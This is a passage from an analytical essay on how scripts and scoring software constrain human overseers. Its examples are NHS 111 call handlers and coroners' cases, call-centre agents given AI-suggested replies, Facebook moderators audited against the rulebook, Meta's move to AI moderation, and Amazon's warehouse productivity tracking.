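William can be heard crying throughout the recording of the 111 call. NHS England's review panel thought a clinician might have recognised it as the cry of a child in distress. If the handler had answered "yes" to the question about abdominal pain, the deadline would have been two hours, and the panel believed that a GP who rang that soon would also have heard him crying.

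The panel found no serious failings in the handler's decisions and noted that the handler had worked as instructed, from a script that handlers are taught not to deviate from. But it also concluded that the handler had not probed enough and should have treated the call as complex and sought a clinician's help. Both expectations are hard to meet, because handlers trained to keep to the questions must also recognise, without medical training, when an answer means they should stop and get help.

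More discretion would not necessarily have saved William, since his doctors had plenty. The GP on Friday did not take his heart rate, and the panel concluded that he should have sent William to hospital. The out-of-hours GP missed the significance of the falling temperature, and the panel thought many GPs would have missed it too.

NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) lists changes to the script. Handlers would now ask whether a young child was severely ill with cold hands or feet. For babies under one whose parents described them as cool, cold or clammy, the least urgent outcome would now be going to an emergency department within an hour. William had turned one just over two weeks before the call, so that rule would not have covered him. NHS England also widened the range of calls that handlers should pass to clinicians.

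### When escalation fails

When an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, coroners in England and Wales must send a report to the organisations that could reduce it, which have 56 days to reply. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 such reports about NHS Pathways between 2015 and 2019. That is a small number compared with millions of calls a year, but coroners only investigate deaths, so the count can't show how often the script fails.

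Oscar Keenan was 30 days old and having trouble breathing when his family rang 111 at 5.31 am on 26 June 2024. The software's outcome was that a GP should assess him within an hour. The GP rang within that hour and sent the family straight to hospital, where Oscar died of sepsis the same day. In *Oscar Keenan*, the coroner (Leach, 2025) criticised "total reliance on the algorithm" and the delay in getting a clinician's assessment.

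NHS England (2025) replied that the algorithm had "functioned as intended" and needed no changes. It agreed with the ambulance service that the handler should have sought a clinician's help immediately, given Oscar's audible breathing and his father's description. But according to BBC News' *Coroner raises concerns over 111 after baby death*, the ambulance service's chief executive said an ambulance should have been sent to Oscar. These positions are consistent only if a clinician on the call would have overridden the software. Almost ten years after William Mead's death, NHS England was relying on a non-clinician to recognise by ear what the scripted questions had missed. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although the ambulance service did apologise.

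Oliver Shelley's case went wrong after the call handler escalated it. His parents rang 999 at 2.51 pm on 22 July 2024 and said they feared meningitis. Oliver, who was 17, was vomiting and less conscious than normal, and had a rash that did not fade when pressed. According to Henderson's *Oliver Shelley* (2026), the handler could not decide which symptom was the main one and asked for help finding a meningitis pathway. The handler then passed the case to the clinicians' queue and told the parents to expect a call within 20 minutes. The call came an hour and 41 minutes later. His parents had taken him to hospital themselves, and he died there that night of meningococcal septicaemia.

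Henderson asked for a dedicated sepsis pathway. NHS England answered that the software sorts callers by symptom and already screens for sepsis in many pathways. "Rash", "vomiting", "headache" and "behaviour change" would all have led to a question about whether Oliver could carry on his normal activities, then to one about the rash, and then to a Category 2 ambulance. The handler was stuck on which to choose. Picking any of the four and carrying on would have worked better than escalating, but the handler evidently didn't know that, and neither the senior colleague nor the information on screen made this clear. Similarly, the teachers RTI observed didn't know why their lessons were structured as they were.

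Even a Category 2 ambulance might have come late. In the bleeding case, which a different triage system handled, the ambulance was not available for an hour and 20 minutes. NHS England acknowledges that its expectations assume there are no such delays. Escalation therefore also depends on a clinician picking up the case in time, which an override does not require.

In a third case, the handler followed the script. Simon Boyd rang 999, and the handler read out that an ambulance "is being arranged". A clinician later spoke to him and, as far as NHS England (2024) could tell, cancelled the ambulance. The coroner worried that the wording lets callers believe an ambulance is on its way when it isn't. NHS England replied that the handler had followed the training and that the software does not account for operational delays. A handler who knows that ambulances are scarce still has to read the line,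 unless the local service has written its own version.

### Handlers and clinicians compared

The best argument for the script comes from a study of 98,946 calls in north-west England in 2019 and 2020. After a handler had assessed each caller with NHS Pathways, a clinician, usually a nurse, assessed the same caller again with different software. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, checked both ratings against hospital records for the next 24 hours. They used two standard measures:

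*sensitivity = hospital patients rated urgent ÷ all hospital patients*

*specificity = other callers rated non-urgent ÷ all other callers*

Handlers had higher sensitivity at every level of urgency, and clinicians had higher specificity. If "urgent" means needing care within an hour, clinicians correctly gave a lower rating to 97.7% of the callers who did not go to an emergency department, and handlers did so for 65.4%.

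| | Handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All calls rated as needing care within 2 hours | 71% | 20% |
| Callers with that rating who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
| Sickest emergency patients rated as needing care within 1 hour | 53% | 23% |
| Sickest emergency patients rated as able to wait more than 6 hours | 5% | 16% |

(The sickest patients are the 3,003 whom emergency staff judged to need very urgent care or immediate resuscitation.)

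Handlers using the script were about a third as likely as clinicians to underrate a very sick patient this badly, partly because they rated most callers as urgent. But those ratings also fill the clinicians' queue with people who could have waited, which is dangerous for someone like Oliver Shelley.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both groups. The study included only calls that the first assessment had passed on for urgent care, so it left out most of the people whom handlers had told to look after themselves, along with any mistakes made in those calls. Callers also heard the clinician's advice last, which probably influenced who went to hospital.

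Clinicians' ratings differed widely. Of the patients who were later admitted to hospital, clinicians had rated 18.6% as able to wait more than six hours. The odds of such a rating were about 16 times higher for clinicians near one end of the range than for those near the other, even after Sexton and colleagues adjusted for the kind of call. Some of those ratings may have been reasonable, since most of these patients went home within a day. Still, a caller's rating seems to depend a good deal on which clinician answers, and reducing that variation is one of the main purposes of a script. The study did not measure how much call handlers varied.

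Clinicians did better than call handlers in a study by Lewis and colleagues of 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. When a clinician was involved, 31% of families were advised to care for the child at home, compared with 0.9% when only a handler was involved. Families were also more likely to follow that advice if it came from a clinician. Children who went to an emergency department anyway were no more likely to need admission, so clinicians do not seem to have kept many seriously ill children at home. But the calls were not assigned at random, and handlers may have passed on calls that differed in ways the records don't show.

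### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NHS England keeps changing which decisions are left to the script. Women over 16 who wanted emergency contraception used to have to speak to a clinician, but under NHS England Digital's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 47.2.0*, a handler can complete the assessment. After another release in September 2025, handlers asked some questions about ectopic pregnancy only if the patient was pregnant or unsure whether she was, according to NHS England Digital's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 49.2.0* (2025).

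In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau*, a coroner notes that the software has no question about cyanosis, a bluish colour caused by lack of oxygen. A patient with this sign can therefore get a Category 2 ambulance when the other triage system used in England would send a Category 1. NHS England has agreed to review the difference.

After Oliver Shelley's death, South East Coast Ambulance Service told its handlers to involve a clinician earlier when a patient has several symptoms or unclear ones. That will help only if clinicians can keep up with the extra calls. The service has also introduced an "Intelligent Clinical Queue", which NHS England describes as new technology that identifies higher-risk patients and puts them first. NHS England does not say whether it uses AI, but software now helps determine how long an escalated call waits for a clinician.

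## Customer-support centres where software suggests and scores replies

NHS 111 providers audit their handlers' calls once a month, but a commercial support centre can have software score every contact. During a call or chat, the software often suggests what the worker, known as an *agent*, should say or do next, and afterwards it scores how the agent handled the contact. The agent is usually the only person who can stop a wrong suggestion from reaching the customer, and the team leader is often the only person who can correct a wrong score.

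### How an optional suggestion becomes binding

*AI and Job Quality*, a study of frontline workers by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes software that customer-service agents in India use. The software scans calls and chats for keywords and offers likely solutions in pop-up menus. It also tracks agents' tone and volume, and may prompt them to speak more slowly or quietly.

Some employers told agents to treat these prompts as suggestions. Others expected agents to follow them except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups remembered prompts that they thought were wrong, but those who could use their own judgment felt they had more control over the quality of their service. Some employers used the software's assessments only for coaching, while others fed them directly into performance reviews, often without the context of the call.

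A score can make a suggestion binding even if no manager orders agents to follow it. According to an article on the news site Portside, AI systems at call centres often give workers failing grades for not sticking to the script. Suppose a centre pays a bonus to agents who follow at least 95% of suggestions, and 10 of every 100 suggestions are wrong. An agent who follows all the good ones and overrides all the bad ones scores 90% and loses the bonus. To keep it, the agent has to pass on at least five wrong answers, so the rule penalises agents who are good at spotting errors.

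Following the software may not protect agents either. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Ameenah Salaam told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the prompts often recommend wrong solutions, some of which may violate company policy, so agents can be disciplined for following them. Salaam is an officer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that bargains over these tools, and she does not say how often this happens. An agent disciplined this way would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

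### An assistant that agents could ignore

The best-known study of suggested replies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software firm. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, were free to ignore the suggestions. Their customers were small businesses, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

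The assistant used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developer trained the model further on the firm's chats, labelled by how well they went, and gave extra weight to the best agents' chats. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. If it had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

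The firm introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited, so agents on the same team got access in different months. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it:

*effect = change in output among agents who got the assistant − change over the same period among agents without it*

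The researchers also adjusted for each agent's experience. Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, which could have biased the results if they favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. But the gain was no smaller when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got access instead of the date the agent did. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to get the assistant, also suggested a gain.

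| Group of agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All agents | +15% |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Fifth who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month | +10% |
| Fifth who followed the most suggestions in their first month | Nearly +25% |

Most of the gain came from speed. Agents finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, while the share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction barely changed on average. New agents learned faster, and those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The suggestions seem to have passed on what the best agents already knew, which would explain why those agents gained so little. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems after they got the assistant, and their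 customers were slightly less satisfied.

On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received, including those they closely matched in replies they typed themselves. This share rose over time, especially among agents who had followed few suggestions at first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the assistant's occasional crashes to test whether agents had learned from it or only relied on it. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. This advantage was small if the outage came a month after they got access, but clear after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start got faster, unlike those who had often ignored them.

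This is some evidence, though fairly weak, against the fear that agents who work from suggestions will forget how to do the job. Outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took during them. An agent who has picked up good phrases and routines may be quicker without being better at noticing a wrong answer.

### What follows for centres where agents must comply

A centre that forces agents to accept every suggestion can't count on the same results, because its customers would also get the suggestions that the agents in the study rejected. The larger gains among agents who followed more suggestions don't show that compulsion would help, because those agents chose which suggestions to follow and may have been the ones with the most to gain. Even the third of agents who followed the most at the start accepted only about half, so the study provides almost no evidence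 about what happens near 100%.

Requiring agents to follow the software's suggestions would probably do the least harm to new agents, much as Bridge's lesson guides seem to have helped inexperienced teachers, but it is harder to justify for the best agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer-service operations, gives another reason not to apply one rule to everyone. The researchers divided agents into five groups. Three groups replied between 6% and 13% faster when they used the AI tool, but one took about 9% longer, and its customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to get in touch again within ten minutes.

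Agents at the software firm were free to ignore suggestions, but this did not fully protect quality. The most skilled agents increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, even though it did not improve their results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of them accepted an adequate suggestion rather than make the effort to write a better reply. This could also make the software worse later, because its developer trains it on the best agents' chats.

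Pay may also have played a part. Managers at the firm estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and the firm based them on targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. These targets gave agents a reason to override bad suggestions in order to solve more problems, but also to accept mediocre ones in order to work faster. Neither target penalised overrides as such, so the suggestions stayed advisory in practice. Under my invented 95% rule, they would no longer have been advisory, even with the same software.

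### Scripts, monitoring and stress

Many agents have much less freedom than those at the software firm. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports a December 2017 survey of 2,100 American call-centre workers represented by the CWA. A quarter had to read company scripts word for word, and another 39% could change them only slightly. About a third had little or no discretion over decisions such as adjusting a price or giving a customer credit. About 70% thought their employers used monitoring data mainly to discipline them.

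Seventy-seven percent of respondents reported high or very high stress. Of the workers under high stress, 70% had to follow scripts word for word or nearly so, compared with 47% of those under low stress. Over half of all respondents felt emotionally drained by their work. Such exhaustion can weaken the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

These figures need some caution because union representatives emailed the survey, and the responses covered only about 5% of the workers the union represented at the main employers. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to reply. Only 4% to 8% of respondents reported low stress, so the low-stress group in the comparison had perhaps 80 to 170 people. Workers under high stress also had shorter breaks between calls, less support from supervisors and greater fear of layoffs, any of which could explain part of the gap. Doellgast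 and O'Brady cite a simulation experiment by Wegge and colleagues, who found more of a protein linked to chronic strain in the saliva of people who had to serve customers quickly while following a script. That finding does not separate the effect of the script from the effect of time pressure.

In a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA call-centre members, which the union ran with Cornell and McMaster universities, most respondents said that automated feedback on their calls made their stress worse, Salaam reports. Similar numbers said it did not make work fairer or improve service. But software that helped agents find information or supported their training was associated with higher job satisfaction. The union's involvement may have affected who responded. CWA's *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI* invites members to a survey by Doellgast and O'Brady under a heading unlikely to attract people who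 like the software. Still, respondents who simply disliked AI would probably not have approved of some tools and objected to others.

Interviews suggest that agents' complaints are often about management more than software. For *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in the UK and Greece. The workers had many worries about new technology, but traced them to the company's culture, its business model and their relations with managers. This fits the Indian case, where similar software left some agents, but not others, in charge of the conversation.

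### Wikipedia editors who challenged a bot

People can improve the software that judges them when they have a way to challenge it. The University of Colorado's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study that Jason Thatcher and four colleagues published in the journal MIS Quarterly in January 2026. The study concerns Wikipedia's volunteer editors rather than employees. In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, which removes vandalism automatically and can therefore overrule a person's edit. At the time it caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism.

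The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot was going through approval. Editors who objected to its judgments couldn't alter the bot, but they could complain to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to contest its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

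The editors' objections improved a useful bot, and they were not arguing against bots in general. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examined four periods in the first half of 2011 when ClueBot NG, a bot that did the same job, stopped working. Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, although other editors and tools eventually removed them.

A support centre would find this hard to copy in full. Wikipedia's editors argued in public, and nobody could cut their pay for it. They also had a committee with power over the bot, whereas an agent who disputes a score usually has to start with a team leader who may have no influence over the software. The study follows a single case, so it can't show how much each change contributed. But correcting the rule, unlike reversing decisions one at a time, helped everyone whose edits the bot would otherwise have wrongly removed.

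### What team leaders can change and agents can contest

A team leader who used to listen to a few calls may now receive a score for every call, with no extra time to check them. If 15 agents each take 50 six-minute calls a day, listening to all 750 would take 75 hours. The leader therefore has to trust most of the scores, and the agents are best placed to point out the wrong ones. But they have little reason to report a score that is too high, so appeals alone would leave those errors uncorrected.

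Letting managers adjust an algorithm's rating may not help much. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports on research in which some managers could change the rating slightly. When the rating was low, they were no more likely to use the algorithm than managers who couldn't change it. Managers who disliked a rating asked how the algorithm had reached it, and they couldn't learn that by adjusting the rating.

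Scoring every call also makes it easier for a manager to justify dismissing someone, according to Sean O'Brady in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026). A union could once answer a complaint about a bad call by pointing to poor training or to the agent's good record over the past year. Now a manager can search AI-generated transcripts for every mistake an agent has made. Even top performers make mistakes, so a manager can build a case against anyone, and O'Brady says arbitrators often don't see it as targeted.

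*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) describes US agreements between the Communications Workers of America and large telecoms companies and airlines. These agreements limit discipline for missing time-based targets, such as average call length, and reserve the data mainly for training. O'Brady mentions another agreement that bans keyword searches of calls. These clauses make a bad score less risky for agents, but they don't give agents a way to correct it.

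That right seems to be rare. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members across all industries. Only 12% said their contract let them correct the data such systems collect about them, and 38% reported any protection concerning automated management. Another 42% didn't know what their contract said, so the true figures could be higher. But a worker who doesn't know about a right to appeal is unlikely to use it, and most American workers have no union contract.

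German agreements go further. At IBM Germany, an ethics council that includes employee representatives hears complaints about AI tools, reviews the tools' recommendations and corrects them if necessary. Deutsche Telekom keeps individual scores away from managers by allowing its systems to report performance only for groups of at least five employees. Agents can see their own figures and may choose to share them, but team leaders are not allowed to ask for them.

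The Deutsche Telekom rule removes most of the pressure to follow a bad suggestion for the sake of a score. It also prevents team leaders from using the data to find an agent who keeps giving customers wrong answers. They must listen to calls instead, which the company's agreements also restrict. A faulty suggestion that goes to the whole team should still show up in the group's results.

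## Content moderators scored on agreement with the rulebook

Social media companies rely on *content moderators*, people who decide whether a post stays up after a user or an AI system flags it. Moderators are closer to overseers than most call-centre agents are, because part of their job is to catch software's false alarms. But Facebook gave its moderators a long rulebook and scored them on how well they applied it. Human auditors at Facebook checked a small sample of each moderator's decisions, whereas software can score every call in a support centre.

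Most of the detailed evidence about this system dates from 2017 to 2020. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report for New York University's Stern business school, counted 15,000 Facebook and Instagram moderators, most of them employed by outside firms such as Accenture and Cognizant. Users and AI systems flagged more than three million items a day. Facebook would not let Barrett visit a moderation site, so the report relies heavily on interviews with former moderators, some of whom were suing the company.

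### One post, from flag to score

Suppose a woman writes "I hate all men" on Facebook. Silver's *Hard Questions* gives Facebook's account of what happens next. Newton's *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (2019) describes the process from the point of view of a Cognizant moderator in Phoenix, Arizona, whom Newton calls Miguel.

1. A user reports the post, or an AI system flags it. Software sends it to a team based on its language or the type of violation.
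2. The post joins Miguel's queue. He spends less than 30 seconds on each post and gets through up to 400 a day.
3. He checks it against Facebook's public standards, its longer internal guidelines and near-daily updates. This post breaks the rule on hatred toward a gender. Under an update from January 2019, it could have stayed up if the writer had added that she had just broken up with her boyfriend.
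4. He deletes it. He could also have left it alone or, if it had been upsetting but within the rules, covered it with a warning.
5. He picks a reason for the deletion. If he removes the right post for the wrong reason, that counts as an error.
6. Each week Facebook randomly selects 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 decisions. A Cognizant auditor, who earns $1 an hour more than he does, checks them, and Facebook employees check some of the auditor's work. The results become Miguel's accuracy score.

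Miguel can ask a more experienced colleague for help, but this takes time, and managers monitor his output. Silver says review teams can escalate hard cases to Facebook's specialists. However, every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged this, apparently because they feared annoying their client. Cognizant staff sometimes made up rules instead. One team leader decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

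### What 98% accuracy means

Barrett reports that Facebook generally set moderation sites a target of 98% accuracy. The target seems to have varied, since Newton gives 95% for Phoenix in February 2019, while SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) gives 98% for Tampa, Florida, four months later. The calculation was roughly this:

*accuracy = audited decisions where the auditor agreed with both the action and the reason ÷ all audited decisions*

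This formula doesn't measure whether the decision was right. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, Cognizant was "correct".

A hypothetical moderator believes the rules give the wrong result in 5% of cases, and is right about each one. The auditor checks 60 typical decisions only against the rulebook.

| What the moderator does | Posts with the right result | Auditor disagrees | Accuracy score |
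|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every rule | 57 of 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Overrides the rules in the 5% of cases | 60 of 60 | 3 | 95% |
| Overrides them and also picks one wrong reason | 60 of 60 | 4 | 93% |

The moderator who decides every post correctly misses a 98% target, while the one who follows the rulebook on three posts, knowing it is wrong, gets a perfect score. Even with a 95% target, the more accurate moderator would fail after choosing just one wrong reason from the menu.

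A sample of 60 is also small. A target of 98% allows only one disagreement, so a moderator whose auditor would agree with exactly 98% of all their decisions would miss the target by chance in about a third of weeks.

Moderators thought some rules were wrong. Miguel had to leave up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because autism was not a "protected characteristic" like race or gender. A year later, Barrett's summary of the rules listed disability as protected. Facebook may have changed the rule, or the Phoenix site may have misread it. If the auditors had misread it too, the error would not have lowered anyone's score.

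Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook's moderators made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. This roughly matches the scores in Phoenix, which were usually in the high 80s or low 90s. If his figure came from the same kind of audit, it mostly measures how often moderators failed to follow the rules, not the harm caused by following them.

Moderators could lose their jobs over a low score, which made the rulebook a binding script. Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, who moderated in Dublin for a firm called CPL, say they lost their jobs because their accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s. In a 2018 interview reproduced in Vice's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators*, however, a Facebook spokesperson said there were "probably very few cases" in which a moderator was let go for making a mistake, and that errors often led to retraining or to a second look at the policy.

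### Why Facebook wanted less judgment

Facebook makes a good case for limiting moderators' discretion. Silver wrote that the company wanted to keep personal views and biases out of decisions entirely, so that in theory any two reviewers would treat the same post alike. Monika Bickert, who led Facebook's policy team, told Barrett that detailed rules made it possible to apply a policy to billions of posts a day. People who post similar things can reasonably expect similar treatment, whichever moderator reviews them.

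Some of Newton's most alarming findings support the company's position. One auditor in Phoenix promoted the idea that the Earth is flat, and a moderator there referred to the "Holohoax". Others began to believe the conspiracy videos they were reviewing. Few users would want these people to moderate posts by their own judgment. Facebook also could not tell from a score whether a moderator had departed from the rules out of good sense or prejudice.

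But consistency makes decisions fair only if the rule is reasonable, and a bad rule that 15,000 people apply faithfully does more damage than one moderator's bad judgment. Facebook therefore needed another way to find out that a rule was wrong. Moderators saw the most posts, so they were well placed to report bad rules if they had the time and somebody would listen.

### Quotas and disputed scores

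Facebook's Silver wrote that moderators had no set number of posts to review and should take the time they needed. But Gray recalls that CPL's team leaders set daily targets that averaged 30 to 60 seconds per post, or about 600 to 800 posts a shift.

Valera Zaicev, another CPL moderator, reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics. In his first year he worked in Facebook's own building, where he could ask its specialists for help and had to review 60 to 80 posts a day. CPL then moved him to its own building, and his target rose to 350 a day. His new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or extremist groups. Under that pressure, he said, moderators tended to leave up posts that perhaps should have come down.

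Both accounts may be accurate, because Facebook left daily management to its contractors. Dwoskin reports in *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* that Facebook told these firms not to press moderators to meet quotas, but that moderators in Austin, Texas, said constant measurement of their accuracy put them under just as much pressure. Miguel had no quota either, but his managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

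The posts also wore moderators down. In May 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had traumatised them. One man told Newton he had used marijuana at work almost every day. A person in that state may know the rules well but lack what Sterz and colleagues call self-control.

Moderators could appeal an auditor's decision, which they called getting their points back. Barrett found that these disputes took a lot of time and caused much bitterness. Gray once deleted a photo of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, which he thought showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, Gray's decision counted as an error, and the photo went back up.

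The former moderator Debrynna Garrett said the disputes in Tampa led to shouting and occasionally a fist fight. An auditor in Phoenix told Newton that he had started bringing a gun to work because moderators threatened him in the car park over their scores. Cognizant said it took such threats seriously and that its policy prohibited guns at work.

Garrett's colleague Clifford Jeudy estimated that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. If an audit of 60 decisions found six errors and he had four overturned, his score would rise from 90% to almost 97%. His estimate is one man's recollection, but a score that can change that much is a weak basis for firing anyone. Either the auditors were often wrong, or they gave in to people who kept arguing.

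Unlike some call-centre agents, Facebook moderators could appeal their scores. But they could argue only that the auditor had misapplied a rule, and they had to keep enforcing a bad rule even if they won every appeal. Wikipedia editors who objected to ClueBot, by contrast, could get its rules changed.

### The Burt Reynolds photo

When the actor Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, fans posted a well-known photo from a 1972 issue of Cosmopolitan in which he lies naked on a bearskin rug with his arm across his groin. The photo broke two of Facebook's rules, because it showed pubic hair and because his genitals were covered by his arm rather than by an object. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* describes what followed.

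Moderators deleted the photo, fans complained on Twitter, and news outlets picked up the story. By the next day Facebook had told reporters that its automatic nudity detection had removed the photo by mistake and that the company would restore it. But the moderators at its contractors Cognizant and Accenture didn't hear about the exception until four days later, and they kept deleting the photo in the meantime.

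A moderator who had read the news could have left the photo up. An auditor working from the same rulebook would probably have marked that as an error, so it was safer to keep deleting it. Facebook had already found the mistake and had strong reasons to fix it, yet the correction took days to reach moderators.

Such delays recurred. Moderators could not contact Facebook directly, so their team leaders collected questions in a spreadsheet, where many went unanswered. Facebook sent policy changes in slide decks of 10 to 20 pages, usually every two weeks. More urgent guidance often appeared on an internal version of Facebook that did not show posts in chronological order. Six current or former Cognizant employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their feed.

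When Senator John McCain died in August 2018, moderators had to decide whether his death at 81 was "premature", because Facebook had stricter rules about mocking premature deaths. Cognizant's managers asked Facebook for a definition only after the televised funeral, and Facebook added one a few months later. A photo of a Salvadoran father and daughter who had drowned on their way to the United States became the day's top news story within an hour, but moderators waited more than 24 hours for guidance on it.

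Bridge, the Kenyan school chain, could also correct a script centrally, but a lesson can usually wait for a revision. A news photo gets most of its views in the first few days, so a correction on the fifth day is too late for most of the posts it was meant to cover. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it was working to improve communication and had given outside moderators a new way to suggest policy changes. Osofsky had also promised in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* that the company would communicate policy updates more smoothly.

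A reporter at BuzzFeed News posted the Reynolds photo on Instagram a year after his death. Software removed it within seconds, but the reporter appealed and got it restored. The exception had evidently reached the people who handled appeals but not the software that made the first decision.

### AI makes the first decision

Software has since taken over much more of the work. In May 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported that large language models were outperforming people in some policy areas, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta was also using the models to screen out posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so reviewers never saw them.

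In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a broader change, saying it would rely less on outside contractors and give AI systems more of the repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic content. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Two summaries of a Financial Times report, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, state that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to raise this to around 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the 90% as a share of staff, but it is a share of review tasks, and only for certain content.

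In Meta's tests, its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, The Decoder reports. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. This is a sensible check of whether a model applies the rules, but like the old accuracy score, it doesn't test whether the rules are right. For example, a model that followed Facebook's 2018 rules perfectly would have deleted every copy of the Reynolds photo.

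AI could at least shorten the delay, because a company can update one model faster than it can retrain thousands of people at several contractors. Meta says it can adjust its models quickly. But the company still has to learn that a rule is producing bad results, and it will have fewer moderators to notice.

APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included people on its integrity teams. TikTok cut trust and safety jobs that summer for the second year in a row, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at the two companies in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026)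 described dismissed TikTok moderators who were fighting back.

### What people can still overturn

Meta says that people will make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account, and will handle reports to the police. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will decide those appeals. The remaining reviewers therefore have clear authority over some of the most serious cases. The Reynolds photo was an ordinary post, and mistakes like that one are serious mainly because there are so many of them.

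The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. These figures are easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000. It has reversed 30% of the appealed removals but only 1.5% of all removals. The true share of mistakes could be higher than 1.5%, since many people don't bother to appeal, and is probably well below 30%, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

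An older example shows how much the choice of cases matters. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts, drawn from more than 900 that readers thought it had handled wrongly. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 of them, or 45%. Because the posts came from complaints, this figure is a poor guide to Facebook's overall error rate. But Facebook's own process had missed errors that the company recognised when an outsider pointed them out.

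Reversals also depend on the rulebook. If a fan had appealed during the four days before moderators heard about the Reynolds exception, a reviewer who followed the rules would have upheld the removal, and the platform would have counted it among the decisions that survived appeal.

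## Amazon warehouses where software directs the managers

Like Facebook's moderators and the auditors who checked them, Amazon's warehouse managers follow a script. Software times the workers and selects one for the manager to question, and in 2026 Amazon was testing software that recommends where people should work. Managers on the floor are well placed to correct these systems because they can see when a conveyor has jammed, while the data show only that a worker has stopped scanning.

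### From a scan to a warning

Amazon's warehouse workers carry handheld scanners that record the time of every scan. The company uses these records to calculate each worker's *rate*, which is the number of items scanned per hour, and *time off task*, which is roughly the time between scans beyond what the company allows.

Managers act on the figures through a program called ADAPT, the Associate Development and Performance Tracker. According to Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, ADAPT covers workers' productivity, quality, safety and behaviour, and managers use it to give positive and negative feedback. Fairwork describes a worker, Aleah, who knows she must keep up an acceptable pace to avoid a "negative ADAPT" but doesn't really know how Amazon calculates her rate.

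Citing an internal wiki, PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* reports that Amazon sets the expected performance level so that 75% of workers meet or exceed it, and resets it from time to time. Workers in the bottom 5% become eligible for written warnings. The third warning is final, and after it the process can "progress to termination". The wiki uses the phrase "quality corrective action", so the 5% rule may apply to scanning errors rather than speed.

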